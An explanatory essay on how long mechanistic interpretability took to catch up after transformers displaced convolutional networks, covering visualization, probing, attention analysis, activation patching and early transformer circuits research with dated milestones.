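# How long interpretability took to catch up after transformers displaced convolutional networks

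## Convolutional networks, their tools, and what counts as catching up

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations its weights and activations carry out. Much of its early work concerned convolutional networks, the image-recognition systems that dominated computer vision from 2012. Transformers then displaced them. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer for language in 2017, and a version for images followed in 2020. Its design differed enough that many methods for looking inside convolutional networks no longer worked unchanged. Researchers adapted some, dropped others and invented replacements. How long this took depends on which methods and which starting date one chooses.

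### The parts of a network

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. In the convolutional networks below the fixed function is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

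activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change from input to input. A layer is a group of neurons that compute in parallel, and its activations are the input to the next layer. An image classifier takes in pixels and outputs a score for each category.

A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of the image, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge in the top left corner also responds to one in the bottom right. The filter's activations form a map with one number for each position. Interpretability papers usually treat the whole map as the output of one neuron, or "unit". A small grid of weights, for instance 5 by 5, connects two such neurons in neighbouring layers, with one weight for each relative position. Many convolutional networks contain max-pooling steps, which shrink a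 map by keeping only the largest value in each small region.

An attention layer is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, each of which is a piece of a word or a patch of an image. The network holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each position. The attention layer compares these vectors to compute a set of proportions, Aᵢⱼ, that fix how much position i takes from position j. The output at position i is the sum over all j of Aᵢⱼ·V·xⱼ, where xⱼ is the vector at position j and V is a matrix of learned weights. A researcher therefore has to run the network on an input to see which positions influence which, and the pattern changes with the input, whereas a convolution's pattern can be read from its weights alone. The transformer's other main component, the MLP layer, has ordinary neurons and processes each position separately.

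A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. The network may represent it with a single neuron or with a direction, which is a particular weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) treated single neurons as a convenient special case of directions. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, a circuit for detecting cars can consist of detectors for wheels and car windows, a detector for cars, and the weights that connect them.

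A neuron that activates on pictures of dogs may not be one the network uses to recognise dogs. Activation patching tests whether the network uses a given activation. The experimenter runs the network on a photograph of a dog and stores one internal activation, then runs it on a photograph of a car and replaces the same activation with the stored value during the run. If the output moves towards "dog", the later layers use the information in that activation. If the output doesn't change, either the later layers don't use that information or it also reaches them by another route. Ablation, a related but cruder method, sets the activation to zero or removes the component.

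### Five milestones, two starting dates

There is no agreed unit in which to measure how well anyone understands a network. Dated events are easier to compare, and five of them cover most of what people mean when they say that the tools for an architecture exist:

- First inspection tool: a published method for displaying what the parts inside the network respond to.
- First causal test: an experiment that changes something inside the network and measures the effect. Changing only the input is a weaker form of the same thing.
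- First worked-out circuit: an account of how identified components build up a feature or a behaviour step by step, with the weights or an intervention to back it.
- First method run on a production model: an application to a network of the size and kind in real use at the time, as opposed to a small stand-in.
- First shared toolkit: public software with which people outside the original group can repeat and extend the analysis.

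The delay is the number of months from a starting date to one of these events. The starting date could be either the architecture's publication or its wide adoption, which for convolutional networks were more than two decades apart. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) traced the design to work by Yann LeCun and colleagues in 1989. Wide adoption came only after *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) presented the network now known as AlexNet. The first published convolutional circuits appeared in March 2020, about 31 years after the 1989 work and a little over seven years after AlexNet.

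The 31 years are a poor measure of how hard the problem was, since for most of that time few people had a convolutional network that seemed worth interpreting. But adoption has no exact date, so someone who wants to report a short delay can pick a later one. Counting from adoption also leaves out the time before a published design became popular, when researchers could already have started studying it.

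Using the same kind of starting date for both architectures matters most. AlexNet marks the adoption of convolutional networks, while the usual starting point for transformers, June 2017, is a publication date. Comparing delays from these two dates includes the months when hardly anyone used transformers but leaves out more than two decades when hardly anyone used convolutional networks. For image models, the choice of transformer date also matters. A tool for vision transformers that came out in December 2021 would be 54 months late if counted from June 2017 and 14 months late if counted from October 2020.

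### From AlexNet to the curve detectors

AlexNet had 60 million parameters (its weights and constants) and five convolutional layers, and it sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Zeiler and Fergus reported that its error rate on the 2012 ImageNet benchmark was 16.4%, compared with 26.1% for the second-place entry. The AlexNet paper appeared at a conference in December 2012, and the month counts below start from that date.

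Zeiler and Fergus published their visualisation method in November 2013, 11 months later. The researcher picks one activation, sets all the others in its layer to zero, and runs the convolutional network backwards from that layer to the pixels. Max-pooling has no exact inverse because it discards information, so the method records the position of each maximum (the "switches") during the forward pass and puts values back in those positions during the reverse pass. The pictures showed corners and edges in the second layer, textures in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects in varied poses in the fifth. In one case, the image patches that most strongly activated a fifth-layer feature map seemed to have nothing in common, but the projection showed that the map was responding to grass in the background.

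They also used the pictures to find and fix faults in AlexNet. Its first-layer filters covered very high and very low spatial frequencies with little between, and its second layer contained artefacts caused by the first layer's large steps across the image. Smaller filters (7 by 7 pixels instead of 11 by 11) and smaller steps removed both faults and improved classification.

The same paper contains a causal test of the weaker sort. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded how the output changed. When the square covered the object, the probability of the correct category fell sharply. When it covered the region that a visualisation had picked out, activity in the corresponding map also fell, which is some evidence that the visualisations showed what the maps responded to. In one example, however, the most active map responded to people's faces, while the classification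 depended on the dog. An ablation study that removed whole layers came closer to testing the network's interior, but only coarsely.

Eleven months is quick, in good part because researchers could adapt methods developed for other purposes or architectures. Zeiler and colleagues had built the reverse network in 2011 to learn without labels, and in 2013 it was used only as a probe. The main alternative, adjusting an image until it excites a chosen unit as strongly as possible, was older still. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review of the field, traces it to work on deep belief networks, an earlier architecture, and Zeiler and Fergus dated that work to 2009.

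Some of these tools transferred badly even within the convolutional family. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) described a network built entirely from convolutions, with no max-pooling and hence no switches. The method of Zeiler and Fergus failed to give sharp, recognisable images for its higher layers. The same paper introduced a substitute that used gradients to pass a neuron's signal backwards through the network, so the delay was close to zero. The change of architecture was small, and the researchers who made it also wanted the images.

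By June 2016, 42 months after AlexNet, there were enough visualization methods to warrant a taxonomy. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) divided them into methods that modify the input, methods that project activations back down through the network, and methods that reconstruct an input from activations. It also included software for applying them.

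All of this work had the weakness that somebody, typically one of the method's inventors, had to look at the pictures and decide what they showed. In April 2017 (52 months), Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced this judgement with a measurement in *Network Dissection*. They assembled images in which people had labelled each pixel with colours, materials, textures, parts, objects and scenes. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds only 0.5% of the time, scaled its activation map up to the size of the image, and marked the area above that level. The unit's score for a concept is the overlap between the marked area and the area labelled with that concept, divided by the area the two cover together. A unit counts as a detector for the concept if its score exceeds 0.04.

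That threshold is low, though Bau and colleagues reported that changing it altered the number of detectors but left the ranking of networks stable. People checking the automatic labels found 71% descriptive in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and only 37% in its first. Labels written by humans scored 91% and 82% in those layers, respectively. The method also cannot find a concept missing from the list of labels.

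Their most important experiment tested whether single neurons are more interpretable than random mixtures of neurons, since earlier work had suggested they are not. Bau and colleagues took the 256 units of the fifth convolutional layer in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, and rotated the space they span, so that each new "unit" was a random blend of the old ones. The rotated layer held the same information, and a later layer could undo the rotation and classify just as well, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. At least in that layer of that network, single neurons matched concepts better than random mixtures did. A longer follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found that interpretability varied widely with architecture and training data, an early hint that a new architecture might be harder to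 interpret.

Meanwhile, generating images for a chosen unit went from giving patchy results to being routine. In *Feature Visualization*, published in November 2017 (59 months), Olah and Schubert found that simple methods worked well once standard optimisation techniques had dealt with the obstacles. The procedure starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation. Without constraints, it tends to produce noise that activates the unit but means nothing to a person, so researchers constrain it, for example by slightly shifting, rotating or rescaling the image before each step. Google Research's announcement of the article, also titled *Feature Visualization* (2017), reported images for every neuron of GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier also known as InceptionV1. The images ranged from edges through textures and patterns to parts of objects.

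In March 2018 (63 months), Google released the code for Lucid, a library that grew out of the company's earlier DeepDream images. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) introduced the library, together with notebooks that anyone could run in a browser without installing anything. The 2016 library meets the plain definition of the first shared toolkit, but Lucid could qualify instead if ease of use is given enough weight.

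These methods show what a unit responds to, but not how the network computes the response. Olah and colleagues explained this for several circuits in InceptionV1 in an essay published on March 10, 2020, 87 months after AlexNet. In the simplest circuit, a neuron that detects a curve at a given angle receives input from cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights from an early detector to a later one of the same orientation form a 5-by-5 grid, with positive weights along the curve and small negative or zero weights around them. Early detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit the later neuron. A larger circuit, four layers deep, detects dog heads. It has separate pathways for heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other before a final set of neurons responds to both.

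In a third, less tidy circuit, one neuron detects cars from wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads that clean signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, meaning that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, and proposed it as a reason some neurons respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two such neurons each have five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations, so nobody can interpret it directly.

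The curve neurons were then studied more thoroughly than any other neurons had been. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined ten of them in one layer. They generated images that excite the neurons, hand-labelled more than 800 photographs without seeing the activations, rotated natural images to watch one neuron stop responding as the next became active, and drew artificial curves, some of which drove activations 24 standard deviations above average. The work took months, although they had expected it to take a week. In January 2021 (97 months), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) completed the argument in *Curve Circuits*. They extracted the algorithm and set the weights of an artificial network by hand to carry it out. The resulting neurons' responses approximate those of the original neurons across a range of radii and orientations.

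Counted from December 2012, the baseline looks like this:

| Milestone | Work | Months |
|---|---|---|
| First inspection tool | Zeiler and Fergus, November 2013 | 11 |
| First causal test | Zeiler and Fergus, on the input and on whole layers | 11 |
| First worked-out circuit | Olah and colleagues, March 2020; in full detail, *Curve Circuits*, January 2021 | 87; 97 |
| First method run on a production model | Zeiler and Fergus, on a near-copy of AlexNet (loose fit) | 11 |
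| First shared toolkit | *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, June 2016; Lucid, March 2018 | 42; 63 |

Strict causal tests, which intervene on particular parts of a network, came somewhat later than the grey square but no later than April 2017, when Bau and colleagues cited studies that isolated or limited portions of a network and tested what it could still do. The production milestone hardly applies to this period, because in 2013 the best model was nearly the same as the one a researcher could train and study. Zeiler and Fergus trained their version of the leading network in 12 days on a single graphics card.

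The 87 months also overstate how long the research took, because most of them passed before anyone began it. The curve project started in mid-2018, and the first published circuits followed less than two years later. They came from a network that *Curve Detectors* described as half a decade old.

### What the tools relied on

The convolutional tools depended on three properties of the architecture, and each matters for what happened when the architecture changed.

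Every neuron in a convolutional network has a spatial map. Network Dissection overlays that map on a labelled picture, and the grey-square test compares the covered area with the area where activity dropped. A language model also has positions, but they are positions in a text, so there are no pixels to outline.

ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to align with individual neurons. If a layer split "curve" evenly between two neurons, ReLU would cut off the negative part of each separately, distorting the combined feature in a way that a feature with its own neuron avoids. The rotation experiment is consistent with this explanation, but it showed only that the alignment exists and did not test whether ReLU causes it. A transformer's MLP neurons have a comparable function, but its residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to, has no such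 function and therefore no preferred set of axes.

A convolutional network's weights are arranged by relative position, so a person can see a curve in a grid of weights, or see that a car detector responds to windows above and wheels below. Because a neuron's value before ReLU is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, *Curve Detectors* could also attribute a neuron's response to earlier neurons by multiplying each one's activation by its weight. Attention has no such fixed grid, because how much it draws from each position depends on the input.

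Convolutional networks were also easier to study because they were smaller, though small size is not inherent to convolution. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to work through one by one, according to Distill, the online journal that published the circuits articles. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, pointed out that models with billions of parameters have millions of neurons, and that there is no accepted way to choose which to study.

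### Whether there was a mature toolkit to lose

Researchers studying convolutional networks did not describe their field as a mature science at the time, though its history is often told as the loss of one. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they had "only scratched the surface of understanding a single vision model", that their field had no consensus on its objects of study or its methods, and that their evidence for the same circuits recurring across networks was anecdotal. Researchers still disagreed about whether networks contain meaningful features at all, and the curve study was partly an attempt to persuade sceptics with an easy case. Most of the effort had also gone into other work. Davies and Khakzar found that "interpretation" in those years usually meant saliency, identifying which parts of an input mattered for a given output.

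Interpretability research on convolutional networks was unfinished in early 2021, but it was far ahead of research on transformers, which had no equivalent of its main results. By then, convolutional networks had a measured vocabulary of units, a public library and at least one algorithm that researchers had read from the weights and rebuilt by hand.

But the toolkit had no method for dealing with superposition until work on language models supplied a partial one. Sparse autoencoders are small networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In June 2024, Gorton (2024) applied them to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found that at least some neurons that researchers had been unable to interpret contribute to representing interpretable features. A tool from work on transformers thus improved the account of convolutional networks, 138 months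 after AlexNet. Some of the delay for transformers is therefore the time it took to solve a problem that nobody had solved for any architecture, so the switch doesn't explain all of it.

The dispute over maturity continues. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the whole field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) judged it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the safety failures that matter most. Interpretability research on an architecture can meet all five milestones without settling that question, so "catching up" can only mean matching what had been achieved for convolutional networks, gaps included.

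## 2017 to 2020: the first tools for language transformers

In its first year the transformer was used mainly for machine translation, and translation researchers were the first to study its internals. Google released BERT in October 2018, 16 months after the transformer paper. It had trained the network on 3.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English, largely by hiding some of the words and having the network predict them. With further training on labelled examples, the same network did well at tasks from sentiment analysis to question answering, so many more researchers had reason to study a single set of weights.

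Studies of BERT appeared within months of its release. In January 2019, Yoav Goldberg tested whether its predictions respected grammatical agreement. Jesse Vig published a tool for viewing its attention in April, and two detailed studies of its internals came out in May and June. This work soon became known as BERTology.

Tools for language transformers appeared quickly in large part because researchers could reuse methods from earlier language models. According to Barez and colleagues, the most popular method of the time, probing, flourished between 2016 and 2019. Language researchers had developed it largely on recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a running state forward. Probing could also be used on transformers because it needs only a vector for each word, which transformers produce too. Few of these researchers had any connection with the group tracing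 curve detectors in InceptionV1.

### What attention maps show

A transformer's attention layer contains several heads, which run side by side with separate weights. At each position i, a head computes a query vector qᵢ, a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. The proportion that position i takes from position j depends on how well the query at i matches the key at j:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ)

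Many models scale the product qᵢ·kⱼ before converting it to proportions. The proportions for each position add up to 1, and a grid of them for a whole sentence is called an attention map. The network computes these numbers on every run, so a researcher only has to save them to make a map. Researchers later used attention maps again when transformers were applied to images.

In late 2018 Alessandro Raganato and Jörg Tiedemann used the attention weights of a translation transformer to build a parse tree for each sentence, and scored the trees. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues tested the 144 attention heads in the smaller version of BERT individually. They treated each head, without further training, as a classifier that takes a word and picks the other word receiving the most attention. They ran the heads on Wall Street Journal sentences with marked grammatical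 relations and compared them with fixed rules such as "always pick the word two places to the left".

One head in BERT's eighth layer linked direct objects to their verbs 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the best fixed rule. Another head linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns 94.3% of the time, against 51.7%. No head did well across all grammatical relations. The best scored 34.5%, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word, and for noun compounds the best head beat the fixed rule by only 0.2 points. Choosing the best of 144 heads for each relation inflates the scores somewhat, but it can't plausibly account for the 47-point gap on direct objects. BERT's original training included no labelled grammar, so the heads must have learned these relations from predicting text.

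Clark and colleagues also found that in layers 6 to 10, more than half of BERT's attention went to the separator, a marker that closes each stretch of text and has no meaning of its own. An even spread would have given it about 1/64. They estimated that from the fifth layer on, a small change in this attention would alter BERT's loss, its error on the hidden words, very little. They guessed that a head attends to the separator when the pattern it normally picks out is absent.

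### Whether attention explains a prediction

A token can have a large attention weight and hardly affect the output, so it is risky to judge a token's importance from an attention map. A dispute over this had started in February 2019, when Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the common practice of highlighting the words with the most attention and presenting them as the reason for a prediction.

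"Attention is not Explanation" (2019) mostly studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top, not transformers. Its premise was that if attention explains predictions, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing it should change the output. The first test compared attention with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word. On a scale where 1 means the two measures rank the words identically and 0 means their rankings are unrelated, the average was about 0.4 for sentences from film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts. For a simpler network without recurrence, it was between 0.65 and 0.7 on the same data.

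Next they shuffled the attention weights at random, 100 times per input, and the output often changed little. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original attention was heavily concentrated on the word "waste", but the search found weights that emphasised "was" instead and gave effectively the same prediction. There were exceptions. When a network had classified a patient as diabetic from hospital notes, altering its attention did change the output, probably because a few words in the notes are enough to identify the condition.

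In *Attention is not not Explanation* (August 2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that the search for alternative attention weights had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them, and had found a new set for each input separately. A model has to compute its attention for every input from one set of parameters, so finding other weights that give the same answer doesn't show that a model could have produced them.

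Their alternative was to train a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. Whether this works seems to depend on the task. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), the method produced different attention for classification, but not for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) raised a more basic problem: unless someone already knows which explanations are plausible for a dataset, a very different attention pattern could be either a trick or a second legitimate explanation. Jain and Wallace had conceded much the same about their own search.

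The case against using attention as a list of important words still looks strong, at least for recurrent networks like those tested. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) explains that the attention layer weighs the recurrent network's intermediate vectors, and the vector at a word such as "waste" may already contain information from anywhere in the sentence. The same worry applies to a transformer from its second layer upwards, since the first layer has already moved information between positions.

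The objection weakens the work of Clark and colleagues much less. They replied that they wanted to know what BERT had learned, and that finding a head that tracks direct objects is informative even if some predictions don't depend on it. But an attention map doesn't show what information the head copies from one position to another or what later layers do with it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* provided part of this explanation for one kind of head, but only in 2022.

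### What a probe can read

Probing examines the network's vectors instead of its attention. The researcher freezes the network, collects the vector for each word at some layer, and trains a small separate classifier (the probe) to predict a property such as the word's part of speech. If the probe predicts well, the vectors contain information about that property.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used probes to find out where in BERT different kinds of information become available. They chose eight tasks, from parts of speech to coreference (which words refer to the same thing). Each probe saw only the vectors for the words in question, so anything it learned about the rest of the sentence had to come through BERT. For each task they trained a series of probes. The first saw only layer 0, the word vectors before any attention, and each later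 probe could also draw on one more layer. The gain from layer l is then

Δ(l) = score with layers 0 to l − score with layers 0 to l−1

The average layer number, weighted by these gains, gives the typical depth at which a task becomes solvable. The order of tasks by depth matched the sequence of steps in older language-processing software, with parts of speech first, then phrase structure, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. The order was the same in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT.

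This order held on average, but individual sentences could depart from it. For "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the early layers labelled "toronto" a place. The label changed to an organisation, the sports team, only after the probes for semantic roles had identified "toronto" as the thing being smoked. Where the information appeared also depended on the measure. In the larger BERT, most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7, but when a probe could mix all the layers freely, it put most weight on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggested that shallow cues settle many of the easy cases early.

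The easy cases are a problem for probing in general. In the data Tenney and colleagues used for single sentences, 89% of part-of-speech labels were already correct at layer 0. A probe that memorises the usual label for each word will therefore score well whatever the network has done. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this by giving every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the labels are arbitrary, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

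| Probe for parts of speech | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate, but the second could learn random labels nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about the vectors it was reading. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity, the gap between its accuracy on real labels and on random ones, to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Selectivity could also reverse a comparison between layers. Probes on the network's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but those on the second were more selective by 5.4 points.

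Hewitt and Liang's objection also applies to BERT, but their figures don't, because they ran these tests on ELMo, a recurrent network. Their remedy, the control task, has been criticized too. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed a different measure that, it argued, needs less tuning of the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) described a probe that looked unselective because it scored 74.48% on a control task, although other tests ranked it as the most selective. Control tasks are still in use, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted them to Llama 3.1 8B, a much later transformer, to check that its probes weren't merely detecting a vector's position in a chain of reasoning.

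Even a perfectly selective probe can't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Tenney and colleagues acknowledged this and added that a probe's failure doesn't prove the information is absent.

### Removing and replacing parts

Researchers have to change a network to find out what it uses. Voita, Talbot and colleagues did this with translation transformers in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, published in May 2019, 23 months after the transformer architecture. The encoder, which reads the source sentence, had six layers of eight attention heads each.

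"Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention" (2019) first ranked the attention heads with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method other researchers had designed to trace an image classifier's output back to individual pixels. It was one of the few tools of these years adapted from image networks. Most of the highest-ranked heads had recognisable functions. Some attended to the previous or next word, some followed grammatical relations, and one in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

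Then they removed heads. They multiplied the output of each head i by a gate gᵢ, which training could push to 0 (head removed) or 1 (head kept), and added a penalty for every head that was likely to stay:

training loss = translation loss + λ · Σᵢ P(gᵢ ≠ 0)

Raising λ removes more heads. For English to Russian, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the model's BLEU, a standard score for similarity to human translations, by only 0.15 points from about 29.6. On film subtitles, which are simpler, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 points of the full model's score. Heads with recognisable functions tended to be removed last, and every type of function was still present when 17 heads were left.

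Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder as they removed heads, so the remaining heads could take over some of the removed heads' functions. Heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to follow grammatical relations as well. The removed heads may therefore have been useful in the original encoder, even though it could adjust to work without them. The extra heads also seem to help during training, because networks trained from scratch with the reduced set translated worse than the pruned ones. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) found similar redundancy in a simplified attention model, which could be pruned to roughly one head for each hidden feature in the data.

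A cleaner test leaves the weights alone and changes one activation during a single run. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues brought this test to transformers in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* in April 2020, 34 months after the architecture was introduced. They borrowed the framework from medical statistics. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect. Statisticians call the aspirin a mediator and estimate how much of the drug's total effect passes through it. Vig and colleagues treated single neurons and attention heads as mediators between the input text and the model's output.

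Their subject was gender bias in GPT-2, a model from OpenAI that predicts the next word. Given "The nurse said that", the model assigned 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or roughly 93. To find the part that passes through one neuron, they kept the word "nurse" but set that neuron to the value it takes for "man":

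indirect effect = (ratio with "nurse" and the neuron's "man" value) / (ratio with "nurse") − 1

This technique is also called activation patching. The opposite experiment measures the direct effect by changing the word while holding the neuron at its old value.

The attention-head experiments used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". In the smallest standard GPT-2, replacing the attention weights of 10 well-chosen heads with those produced when "she" was changed to "he" had as much effect as replacing the weights of all 144. The first six heads selected were in layers 4 and 5. A randomly initialised GPT-2 showed no such concentration. Of the three heads with the largest effects, one attended to the stereotypical person, another to the words just after that person, and the third to the other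 person.

Ten of the 144 heads can match the full effect without accounting for everything the heads do, because the selection leaves out many heads that pushed the other way. The method also needs a pair of texts that differ in the right way and a single number to track. Still, Vig and colleagues could now show that a head's attention altered the output, which attention maps and probes could not do. They showed this for the tenth head in layer 5, which visual inspection had already linked to coreference.

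### Reading a prediction early

The last of these tools came from outside the universities. In August 2020, at 38 months, a pseudonymous blogger called nostalgebraist posted a method called the logit lens. GPT-2 ends by normalising the final vector at each position and multiplying it by a matrix, which gives a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, the vector has the same length all the way through. A researcher can therefore apply the final step after any layer l:

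scores after layer l = W · normalise(hₗ)

Here hₗ is the residual stream after layer l, and W is the model's own output matrix. The result is a ranked list of possible next words, as if the network had stopped at layer l. In GPT-2, plausible guesses often appeared around the middle layers, and later layers refined them towards the final prediction.

Unlike a probe, the logit lens has no classifier to train, so memorised labels can't inflate its results. But it relies on the middle layers encoding predictions in the same way as the last one. Nonsense output may therefore mean that the layer contains no prediction, or that the output matrix is the wrong way to read it. A later version, the tuned lens, addresses this by learning a separate translation for each layer. Like a probe, the logit lens only reads the vector, so it can't show which component put the prediction there.

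### The milestones at the end of 2020

By December 2020 the transformer was 42 months old and BERT was 26 months old. Four of the five milestones had at least a loose claimant:

| Milestone | Work | Months from June 2017 | Months from BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| First inspection tool | Raganato and Tiedemann, late 2018; Jesse Vig's attention viewer, April 2019 | about 17; 22 | about 1; 6 |
| First causal test | Voita and colleagues, with retraining; Vig and colleagues, without | 23; 34 | 7; 18 |
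| First worked-out circuit | None | more than 42 | more than 26 |
| First method run on a production model | Jesse Vig's viewer, on BERT; Tenney and colleagues, with measurements | 22; 23 | 6; 7 |
| First shared toolkit | Jesse Vig's viewer (attention only) | 22 | 6 |

The date for inspection is approximate, since anyone who ran a transformer could have looked at its attention weights from the start. The case for a toolkit in this period is even weaker, because several groups released the code for their own experiments, but no toolkit yet did for transformers what Lucid had done for image networks.

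The causal tests on transformers compare well with the record for convolutional networks, where experiments on particular parts of a network can be confirmed only by 52 months after AlexNet. No circuit had yet been found in a transformer, but this was not late by the same standard. At 42 months after AlexNet, the first convolutional circuits were still almost four years away, even though counting from the adoption of convolutional networks favours them.

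In the nurse and farmer example, Vig and colleagues knew which heads mattered and which words those heads attended to. To describe a circuit, they would also have needed to know which earlier components supplied the information that the heads matched on, what the heads then copied, and how the later layers turned it into a preference for "was caring". Nobody had traced a chain like that from input to output for any behaviour of a language transformer.

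## 2021 to 2022: working out how a transformer computes

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), published on December 22, 2021, was the first account to trace a computation through a transformer from input to output. It appeared 54 months after the architecture and 38 months after BERT. The paper rewrote the transformer's equations so that researchers could read some of the model's behaviour directly from the weights. Chris Olah, whose group had traced the circuits in InceptionV1, led the project at Anthropic, an AI company. According to Transformer Circuits Thread, the website that hosts the paper, the work builds heavily on the original circuits series, which ended in April 2021.

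Elhage and colleagues started with models far smaller than any in practical use. Their models had at most two layers, with no MLPs, while GPT-3, a large language model of the time, had 96 layers. MLPs hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but the team left them out, partly because it had made much less progress on MLP neurons than on attention heads. They also ignored normalisation, which mostly rescales the vectors.

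### The residual stream as a sum

At each position, the residual stream starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers, and every layer adds its output to it. The final vector is therefore a plain sum, and the logits for the next token are a fixed matrix times that sum:

x_final = W_E·t + (output of layer 1) + (output of layer 2) + …

logits = W_U·x_final

Here t is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the token, W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U is the output matrix. The stream does no processing of its own, so a late layer can read what an early layer wrote many steps before. Multiplying one layer's writing matrix by another's reading matrix shows how strongly the two layers are connected, however far apart they are. Elhage and colleagues called these products virtual weights.

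The residual stream has no preferred set of axes. Rotating every vector in it by a matrix R leaves the model's output unchanged if each matrix that writes to the stream is also rotated (W becomes R·W) and each matrix that reads from it undoes the rotation (W becomes W·Rᵀ). There is therefore no more reason to expect the 300th number in a residual-stream vector to have its own meaning than to expect it of any mixture of the vector's 768 numbers. When Bau and colleagues rotated a layer of AlexNet, far fewer concepts had a matching unit. But nothing in the transformer's design gives a reason to expect such a loss in the residual stream, so inspecting it one number at a time makes little sense.

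Many neurons also share the stream's dimensions. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer transformer, 100 neurons have written to the stream for every dimension. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads free up space by writing the negative of what they read. They expected the stream to be unusually hard to interpret directly and studied the paths through it instead.

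### Where a head reads and what it copies

Descriptions of attention usually stack the results of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiply it by a single output matrix. Cutting that matrix into one block per head gives the same answer as a sum of separate head outputs, so each head can be studied as an independent term. For one head, the output at position i is

h(x)ᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_O·W_V · xⱼ

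The matrix W_V turns the residual stream at position j into the value vector, and W_O writes the result back into the stream. The attention proportions Aᵢⱼ come from the query and key matrices through the same conversion as before, called softmax:

Aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (xᵢᵀ · W_Qᵀ·W_K · xⱼ)

An attention head's four matrices always act in two pairs. W_QK = W_Qᵀ·W_K determines where the head reads from, and W_OV = W_O·W_V determines what it copies from there and in what form. Elhage and colleagues called these the QK and OV circuits. With a residual stream of 768 dimensions, W_OV is a 768-by-768 matrix. But a head with 64 dimensions can carry only 64 numbers from one position to another, so it usually reads from and writes to a small part of the stream.

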